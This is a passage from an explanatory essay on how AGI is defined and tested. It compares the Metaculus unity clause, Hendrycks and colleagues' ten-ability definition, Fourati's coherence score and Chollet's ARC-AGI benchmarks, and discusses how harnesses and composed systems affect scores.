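A fuller dispute took place in January 2026 in the comments on Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post that used the Metaculus forecasts to argue that AGI might arrive that year. A commenter, fergusq, objected that most of the four tasks in the forecasts are narrow, so passing them would not show generality. Colbourn replied that the point was for one unified system to do all four without special training for only those tasks, and that such a system would be able to do much else.

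But the question has no rule about special training, as fergusq pointed out. Someone could take GPT-5 and train it further on SAT mathematics, Winograd problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) would handle everything, so there would be no separate sub-systems, and the network might have become worse at unrelated tasks. Colbourn conceded the point but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this. At the end of the exchange, the two still disagreed strongly about how useful the forecasts are. fergusq argued that if forecasters read the clause differently, their combined estimate is not a forecast of any one thing.

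Fergusq has the better case on the wording. To use the earlier example, a single network that scored 87.5% on ten tests and 20% on the eleventh would satisfy the clause, although it has exactly the weakness that makes the specialists objectionable. There is a similar worry about the harder Metaculus question. A very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76%, and its creator gave the example of a rigid model that cannot develop new capabilities for itself.

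### Explanations and specialised parts

The outward signs of unity are also easy to fake. Suppose the builder of the ten specialists adds a language model that reads each task and the chosen specialist's answer, then writes an explanation. For the game, it could watch the screen and name the objects on it. The system would then show the signs of unity suggested in the Metaculus question, but if the language model had been trained only to comment on those ten kinds of task, the system could still score 20% on the eleventh test.

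This is somewhat less damaging than it looks, because a component that correctly explains a mathematical solution probably knows a fair amount of mathematics, and one that could explain any kind of work might be able to do much of it. However, nobody has to check that the explanation describes how the system reached its answer. The questions are explicitly not about introspection, so fergusq reads them as allowing made-up explanations. Single networks can also make up explanations, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence whether the system is one network or many.

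A more revealing check would send information the other way. A tester could tell the system, in words, that a certain object in the game has become dangerous, and see whether it starts to avoid the object. A commentator attached to a separate game-playing program could describe the object accurately without affecting the play. When people call a mind unified, they probably mean that what it learns in one activity is available in the others. The Metaculus questions do not require such sharing, although the imagined pack mind tineAI would have it even with four parts.

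Unity also can't mean having no specialised parts, since that would disqualify people, whose brains have them. The Metaculus wording excludes only parts "specialized to tasks like the above". The brain regions that handle vision also help with reading, driving and cooking, and no region is dedicated to a task like the SAT. A composed system could be divided in the same way, with components for vision, memory and language that all contribute to most tasks. It would arguably pass, as might a team whose orchestrator had learned to combine its members in new ways. But the clause sets no threshold for specialisation, so careful judges could disagree about a general model that hands its chess games to a chess engine.

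Four hypothetical systems show where this leaves the clause:

| System | Ten listed tests | Eleventh test | Under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists and a router | 87.5% | 20% | Excluded |
| The same, plus a component that writes explanations | 87.5% | 20% | Excluded by the wording, but shows the sign of unity |
| One network trained for the ten tests | 87.5% | 20% | Allowed |
| A team of models that copes with unfamiliar tasks | 80% | 80% | Unclear |

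A judge can use the clause to identify a crude assembly of specialists if the judge can inspect the system or the system cannot explain its work. The judge cannot use it to detect narrowness, because the third system passes. A strict judge might also use it to reject the fourth system, the only one of the four that does well on the new test.

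## The view that a system must have every basic ability without workarounds

A tester worried about narrow specialists could list the mental abilities that people have and test each one, rather than require a unified system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and adds that strength in one ability should not make up for the lack of another. Composed systems have the most trouble with this second requirement, which a system could fail even if it met the first.

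### Ten abilities and one score

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory sorts dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list, into broad ones, such as working memory, and places general intelligence above them all. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten that an AI can show without a body. Each is worth 10 points out of 100:

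| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
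| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story after two days of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer questions without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

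Hendrycks and colleagues give on-the-spot reasoning the same weight as the other abilities because, although it predicts performance on many other mental tasks in people, that correlation may not hold for AI. They also describe tasks instead of fixing one set of questions, so that anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. They accept that two graders could reach different totals. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

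Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, which is a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. For full marks on the pattern puzzles, for example, a system must do at least as well as a person at the 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough to earn one.

GPT-5's score of 57% is now old, but the definition's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the original table in November. Newer models would presumably score higher. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness to improve, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Todd also guessed that even a perfect score would fall short of AGI, because some missing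 abilities are hard to benchmark.

In the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note introducing the essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in those dates.

### Long contexts and search

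Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. They argue that these contortions create a "brittle illusion of general capability" and lead people to misjudge how close AGI is.

The main example Hendrycks and colleagues give is long-term memory. A language model usually stops learning when its training ends, but within a session it can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Developers therefore load entire codebases or long records of past work into the window, and the model seems to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Khoja and Hiscott compare the result to amnesia, since the model starts afresh with every session.

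To prevent this substitution, the tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in a new one, with external tools off. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the system might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, recognise a voice or recite a limerick. After a week's worth, it might have to apply a user's preference for the Oxford comma without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tests.

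The other example is search. Models often invent facts, and developers reduce this problem by having them look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this hides the fact that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no growing record of its own experiences. For full marks on accurate recall, a system working without search must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate above 30% and report that Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often.

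The point about search is convincing as a point about measurement. Burnell and colleagues otherwise favour testing a system with its built-in tools, but they agree that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. Search is still a legitimate way to make a product more useful, but it should be turned off when testing what the system remembers.

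### When a module counts as memory

Hendrycks and colleagues allow some modules. They suggest that a long-term memory system might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in new experiences. Their example is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the original network unchanged. A composed system could therefore include a separate memory component and still get full marks. However, they give no general rule for telling such a module from a workaround.

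Cost cannot be the rule for telling a workaround from a basic ability. Long contexts may be inefficient today, but prices fall, and a module that retrains itself after every conversation could be expensive too. Physical separateness cannot be the rule either, because an engineer can detach an adapter from a model about as easily as they can detach a database.

The difference might be that the adapter stores experience in weights, while a notes file stores it as text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the parts that developers build around models, offers some support for this. It notes that a shopping list does not enlarge the shopper's memory but changes the task from recalling the items to reading them. That is a reason to deny that the shopper remembers the items, but the shopper and the list together do retain them, and the claim that a composed system is AGI is about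 the whole system. Burnell and colleagues would judge memory by how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately, whatever the mechanism.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes an experiment to settle such cases. The tester runs the same tests with all of a system's supports intact, then with the supports damaged (for instance, a database with 30% of its entries corrupted or missing), then with none. If each step lowers scores by less than 20 percentage points and the overall pattern of strengths remains, the support is "compensation", meaning it aids an ability the system already has. If performance collapses, the support is a contortion. In Reynolds's invented figures, scores fall from 80% to 70% to 65% for a system with compensation, and from 80% to 45% to 20% for one with a contortion.

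Removing a part shows how much a system depends on it, which is useful to know if a database might fail. It is less useful for deciding whether an ability belongs to the system or to the part. Removing a LoRA adapter also removes everything the adapter has learned, so by this test the module that Hendrycks and colleagues would accept would look like a workaround. People who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can no longer form most new long-term memories, but nobody concludes that the hippocampus was a workaround. Reynolds avoids the problem by evaluating a single model and treating databases and tools as its surroundings, but whether they are surroundings is the point in dispute for a composed system.

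A more promising criterion is what the rest of the system can do with the stored experience. Hendrycks and colleagues say that search is no substitute for "holistic, integrated memory", and a tester can look for integration. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes current systems' memory as external and only weakly integrated into their reasoning. On this criterion, a notes file would count as memory if the system wrote useful notes without being told to, consulted them at the right moments, revised them when they were wrong, and used them in unfamiliar tasks.

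Some of the storage tests distinguish an ability from a workaround better than others. A system could pass the tests of verbatim memory, worth 3 of the 10 points, with little more than a plain text file, which can reproduce a limerick perfectly. But to apply a preference unprompted, or to carry out a procedure learned last week on a new dataset, the system must recognize that an old experience is relevant.

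A weight-adjusting module could fail the same tests in a team of models, because an adapter changes only the model it belongs to. If the language model learns a person's name and the audio model learns the voice, neither can match the name to the voice unless the software connects them. In one of the tests, a system hears a voice after 48 hours' worth of experiences and must name the speaker. A team could pass, but every model that needs the memory would have to be able to use it.

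### GPT-5 with a set of specialists

Suppose a builder adds specialist models to GPT-5 until the system gets full marks for every ability except memory storage. Some plausible specialists existed even in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott report that voice models from a startup, Sesame AI, far outperformed those of the leading AI companies. The example still makes the builder's task look easier than it is, because some tests need several abilities at once. In one test, the system watches a stream of images while listening to a stream of sounds, and must notice when either matches the item two steps back. Separate specialists for sight and hearing would need something that keeps track of both streams.

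With nine abilities at 100% and one at 0%, the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\%.$$

The score has risen by 33 points since GPT-5's 57%, yet the system still cannot remember yesterday. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives a very different answer:

$$\left(100\%^{\,9} \times 0\%\right)^{1/10} = 0\%.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues warn of almost the same case, in which a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the cognitive profile (the separate scores for each ability) along with the total.

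A system can reach the 100% threshold only if it has no gaps, because no ability can score more than full marks. The average therefore doesn't lead to a false verdict of AGI here. It becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of progress or lower the threshold. At 95%, the figure in Khoja's forecast, a system could miss half the marks for memory storage and still pass if it were perfect at everything else.

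Changing the weights does not necessarily solve this problem. Reynolds objects to equal weights because a slow system can still learn, while a fast one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. But Reynolds's own illustrative weights, taken largely from human test data, give storage only 7%, so the system with amnesia would score 93%, higher than with equal weights. Reynolds also proposes a separate measure of whether learning lasts, which would detect the amnesia.

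### A score that penalises uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but changes how they combine. The idea is that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, so a strength should only partly make up for a weakness. The formula is a family of averages:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \cdots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

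- $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$, as a fraction of full marks.
- $n$ is the number of abilities, here ten.
- $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more.
- A score of zero counts as one millionth, a floor that keeps the calculation from breaking down.

At $p = 0$, where the formula as written would divide by zero, Fourati uses the geometric mean. At $p = -1$ the result is the harmonic mean, which is stricter. For two abilities at 100% and 25%, the result is 62.5% at $p = 1$, 50% at $p = 0$ and 40% at $p = -1$.

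Rather than choose one setting, Fourati averages over all of them from $-1$ to $1$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{AGI}_p \, dp$$

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". The first two rows below are Fourati's results, and the other two apply the formula to GPT-5 with its specialists:

| System | Average | Geometric mean, with the floor | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
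| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with specialists, memory storage at 0% | 90% | 25% | 38% |
| The same, memory storage at 10% | 91% | 79% | 77% |

(Fourati used an earlier figure of 58% for GPT-5.) The geometric means of 16% and 25% are above zero only because a floor value replaces the zero for storage. With a true zero, both would be 0%, and a smaller floor would bring them closer to 0%.

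The coherence score works as Fourati intends in the third row, where a system that looked nearly finished drops to 38%. The fourth row is more worrying because ten per cent of memory storage is a single point, given for recalling short sequences such as a phone number or a limerick, and a system could earn it with a text file. If a grader counts the system's notes file as part of the system, the coherence score doubles, while the ordinary average moves by one point. Fourati reports a similar effect from raising GPT-5's storage to 30% and takes it as a sign that fixing the weakest ability brings large gains. It also means that a disputed decision about one component can outweigh everything else in the score.

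As outside support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, and that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its 58%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different number.

The formula also treats every ability as equally indispensable. A blind, well-educated adult would score at or near zero on visual processing, and so could not get much above 38% overall, however brilliant. Blindness does not remove general intelligence, although Fourati argues that people's abilities depend on one another and that extreme imbalance goes with impairment. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The requirement is more persuasive for memory, since a system that cannot retain anything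 will struggle with any job too long for its context window.

### Reasoning in writing

The rule against workarounds is hard to reconcile with chain of thought, which Hendrycks and colleagues permit. Many models use this practice, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. The scores for GPT-5 come from its "Auto" mode, in which it reasons at length on some questions. Khoja and Hiscott credit reasoning models with much of the progress since GPT-4, which scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. But such a model uses its strength in producing text to make up for a weakness in solving problems directly. It is hard to see why this would not count as a contortion if relying on a long context does.

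One reply is that people also talk themselves through problems, and Burnell and colleagues list generating internal thoughts, in language or otherwise, as an ability in its own right. That is a sensible reason to allow written reasoning, but it makes resemblance to people the criterion, and people also keep diaries, so the same criterion would allow external notes. Another reply is that the model does the reasoning without outside help, but this is also true of a model reading its own context window, so this reply would allow that workaround too.

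The objection therefore succeeds against the idea of a contortion as Hendrycks and colleagues explain it. People's abilities constantly help one another, as they say when they describe solving a mathematics problem or following a film, so a system cannot be disqualified just because one of its abilities helps another.

The objection weakens the tests much less. A model that solves an unfamiliar puzzle by writing out its reasoning has still solved it. A model that relies on its context window fails the storage test because the new session begins without the old text, whether or not that reliance is called a "contortion". The objection would be stronger if a system passed the storage tests by some unusual means and the tester then refused to give it the marks.

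### Switching parts off

The instruction to disable external tools matters here. A further objection is that switching off parts of a candidate assumes AGI will be a single, self-contained mind like a person's, rather than something like tineAI, an imagined pack mind.

The objection is right about built-in parts. If a company sells a model and a memory store as one product, and the AGI claim is about that product, then a test without the store does not test the product. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of an external tool, but they do not say how to classify a notes file or a second model.

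But a tester can disable a tool without assuming that the system is a single mind. Schools take away phones before an exam without making any claim about how minds work. Turning off internet search during a memory test is the same kind of control, and it would be equally reasonable for a system of ten models that stayed connected. tineAI could take all the tests with its four parts linked, and would risk failing only if the tester classed some of those parts as tools.

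A composed system can therefore be AGI under this definition, provided it gets full marks using its own components and no outside help. A system that fell short might still be extremely important. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, and they separately define "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

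## The view that AGI means learning new skills as efficiently as people do

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly test what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it without making the system better at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did for chess with Deep Blue, or supply so much practice that the system has met something close to every case it will face. A program could then do well by finding the nearest stored example and copying its answer.

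Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Suppose two students get the same mark in French, but one grew up in Lyon and the other started learning six months ago. The mark is a fair measure of their French, but to judge which of them would pick up Japanese sooner, we also need to know how much experience each had with French.

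### Chollet's formula

Chollet averages a system's efficiency over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- $T$ is one task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the tester places on it.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task.
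- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the training nor the system's starting state supplies.
- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that is in the system at the start.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the share that the system receives as new and relevant information during training.

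Chollet defines all three shares with Kolmogorov complexity, the program-length measure that Legg and Hutter use to weight environments. A system scores well if it needs little built-in knowledge and little practice to reach the required skill on tasks that leave it a lot to work out.

If developers build the whole solution to a task into a system at the start, it has nothing left to work out, so it scores zero on that task however well it performs. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it full credit for the same performance. A language model's training text could count either as experience or as part of its starting state. Both are in the denominator, which limits how much the choice matters.

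### Tasks that are new to the developers

A system can succeed on examples it has never seen because its developers knew what the examples would be like. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation. He asks for developer-aware generalisation, in which neither the system nor its developers have encountered the situation before. Otherwise, the developers can solve the problem themselves and build the solution into the system.

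Chollet's own benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows how hard this is to guarantee. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The people who wrote those operations knew what kind of puzzle to expect.

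Later developers could instead have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The exact test puzzles were secret, but the model's training had evidently included many similar ones.

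### The builders' share of a composed system

Chollet's formula treats a group of models as one system. Everything the system contains at the start counts towards its priors, including the knowledge built into each model, the rules for choosing between models and the order of the steps. If people picked a specialist model for each task and wrote the rules joining the models, part of the resulting skill comes from those people.

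Suppose two teams have to learn an unfamiliar card game well enough to win 80% of the time against a fixed opponent. Team A consists of general-purpose models that work out the game by playing it. Team B has the same models plus a specialist, which its builders made because they knew that the test would involve a game of this kind, and a router that sends every card game to the specialist. Both teams reach 80%. With invented figures for the shares, and the task's value set to 1, they score as follows:

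| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 80% | 80% |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chollet's score | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.2 |

Team B needed less practice, so a tester who recorded only the amount of practice would call it the better learner. To compare the teams fairly, that tester would have to choose a game that the builders had not foreseen. Team B's specialist would then be of little use, and the team would have to rely on the same general-purpose models as Team A.

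By this measure, a single network trained for ten listed tests is no better than ten specialist models and a router, whereas the Metaculus clause about unity excludes only the specialists. A composed system also gets credit for any part it makes during the test. ARC Prize's September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes such a case. Given a way to run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then others to handle combat and moving guards, and one to check its predictions against what happened. People supplied the coding environment, but Astra designed the solvers. An orchestrator that learned during a test which models to combine would deserve similar credit.

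Many real systems fall between Team A and Team B. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry for the foundation's 2026 contest that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The system's agents test guesses about a game with short runs of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so the system had to discover their rules. But people decided how it would investigate and what it would write down, and they trained the weights of one submitted version further by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success). Frieder credits the result to many such choices working together. These choices are useful engineering, but they make it hard to tell how much of the score is due to the system and how much to its builders.

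### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. The foundation adds that the system must adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, tests this with 135 small games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and kept 110 private.

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

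The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. They allowed only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, judging two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. They made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately gave them different mechanics.

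To calibrate the games, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game once, without having seen it before. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of those people finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Originally it was the second-best player's number, but in April the foundation changed it because one lucky early choice could decide that figure. An AI system's score for a level is

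$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a system that finishes four levels out of five, which can get at most 66.7% for the game however efficiently it plays. The total is the average over all games.

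The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 players succeeded. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objected that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed, which makes people look better than they are. This was a fair criticism of how the foundation described the gap between people and AI when the best AI systems scored under 1%. Because the baseline leaves out failures, a system that reaches it is also doing better than a typical person who takes the test.

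### GPT-6 Astra and the human baseline

At the launch in March, the best model on the foundation's official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra used software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and it scored much lower without that software. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

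ARC Prize found that the strongest models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game operates. It had predicted that AI would still need many more actions than people even once it could finish the games. By this measure, it says, Astra has matched and surpassed human performance.

It still does not call Astra AGI, explaining that the games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It had also said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. This is consistent with its definition, which requires a system to learn *any* skill that a human can. The games cover only a small range of skills, so passing them supports a claim of AGI only a little, though failing them counts heavily against it.

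But the foundation has had to change its argument. In April, it called its human data "the receipt" for its claim that AGI did not yet exist. Five months later, the gap between people and AI in those data had closed, and the foundation's case rested on skills that the games do not test. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A human baseline for those tasks may be harder to establish, because most people seldom come up with a new idea in a 90-minute session.

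Astra's result also comes from one model with its supporting software, so it is not evidence that teams of models learn efficiently. The foundation's rules would probably let a team of models enter. For its official leaderboard, the foundation wants systems that have not been specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3 and are available through a general-purpose interface. It acknowledges that it cannot see what runs behind such an interface, so a company could enter several models sold as one product without anyone else knowing.

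### Measuring what the builders contributed

Nobody can calculate the builders' share exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score. Chollet accepts that fully measuring a system's priors is impractical. Counting the parts that people wrote doesn't give a reliable estimate either. In an early round of the 2026 contest, ARC Prize noted that one prize-winning entry got its best score with all its extra components turned off. A short hint may matter a great deal, but Chollet's formula would count it as only a few bits of prior knowledge, even if someone took a year to find it.

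In practice, Chollet proposes controlling the developers' contribution to a system's performance instead of measuring it. The tester uses tasks that are new to the developers and require only a few basic ideas that people and machines can both be expected to have. The foundation also keeps software written for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard, because it does not want to measure the human intelligence that went into designing a system for the test. It had found that such software could raise a model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave the same model at 0% on another.

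This works well against a specialist system built for a known game, but is less reliable against one trained on similar games. By September, developers had been able to study the public games for months, and outsiders cannot easily find out whether a company trained its model on thousands of imitations. The private games have different mechanics, which reduces the benefit of such training but probably does not remove it.

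### What people inherit

People also start with built-in knowledge, because their brains evolved to expect solid objects and other minds. The adults in the test centre had decades of experience too. It may seem unfair to count built-in knowledge against a machine but not against people.

Chollet counts prior knowledge for both people and machines. He proposes testing them on tasks that need only the knowledge people have from birth or early childhood, so that neither gains much from other knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 follows this approach as far as it can, but adults still bring learned habits, such as pressing every key to see what happens, and a language model has been trained on many descriptions of people doing that.

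In Chollet's formula, a part adds to a system's priors only as far as it contains the solution to the task at hand. A composed system can therefore have greater priors than a person for a game invented last year, because its builder may have seen the game and prepared a specialist for it. Evolution also assembled the brain from specialised parts, as someone defending a composed system might point out, but none of those parts could have evolved for that game.

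### Actions are only one cost

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the ARC-AGI-3 score does not penalise internal computation. A hundred models could exchange messages for an hour before each move, or test it in a simulation they had written, and the move would still count as one action. This suits composed systems, which can use a lot of computation on each decision.

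The foundation made this choice openly. It wanted to know how much experience a system needs, which Chollet's formula also measures, since the formula doesn't include computing time. The foundation publishes costs separately. Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. So Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but cost far more per game. A definition of AGI that requires human efficiency should specify whether it means efficiency in experience or in cost.

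### Quick learning and everything else

Solving new problems on the spot is only one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, praises Chollet's definition as workable. One speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

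Chollet holds that intelligence is a process and skill is what it produces. This is a good reason to distinguish stored knowledge from the ability to learn, but it is less persuasive as a definition of AGI for someone interested in work. A team of specialist models that could already do most jobs would transform the economy even if it learned slowly, and it might well meet OpenAI's definition while failing Chollet's.

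The games in ARC-AGI-3 also test learning only over a few minutes. An apprentice electrician learns over several years, with long gaps, from teachers who explain things and from mistakes that may go unnoticed for months. A system could master an unfamiliar game faster than the apprentice and still be unable to learn the trade, and none of the games would detect that inability.

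## What counts as part of the system: models, harnesses, tools and people

GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games, using software that kept its earlier reasoning between moves. The model scored much lower without that software, so the claim that the system learns such games as efficiently as people do depends on counting the software as part of the system.

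The four views of AGI answer this question differently. If only the behaviour of the whole matters, everything the builder offers together counts as part of the candidate system. The Metaculus clause about a unified system allows a harness without specifying how specialised it may be. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools because they think some aids are capability contortions, which hide a missing ability behind a strong one. Chollet would credit whatever people prepared for the test to those people. Testers have run the same models on ARC-AGI-3's games with different software around them, which helps show how much the choice matters.

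### GPT-5.6 Sol's lost reasoning

The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Some software still had to show the model each grid, relay its move and determine what it would see on the next turn. That software was also a harness, though a very simple one, and the foundation later called it the Standard harness.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness discarded two things the model needed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026).

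One was the model's private reasoning, which Sol writes in messages the user does not see before replying with a move and perhaps a short note. Suppose Sol works out that clicking a red cell rotates a bridge, and plans its next six clicks. The official harness kept the first click and the note but deleted the reasoning, so on the next turn Sol had to interpret the game again from a list of moves, without its plan. With "retained reasoning", the private messages stay in the conversation, so Sol can continue with the second click.

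The harness also dropped the early part of the game, because it removed the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, and a game can take hundreds of moves. With "compaction", the software summarises a history that has grown too long and the model continues from the summary, so a rule that Sol discovered on the first level can survive to the sixth.

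With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports the gain for the two settings together. Any practice Sol had with the public games in training doesn't explain the rise, because both runs used the same model and games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

Sol's 38.3% is easy to misuse, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's score comes from the 55 "semi-private" games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, on which Sol scored 7.8%.

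### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation tried each one at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
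|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
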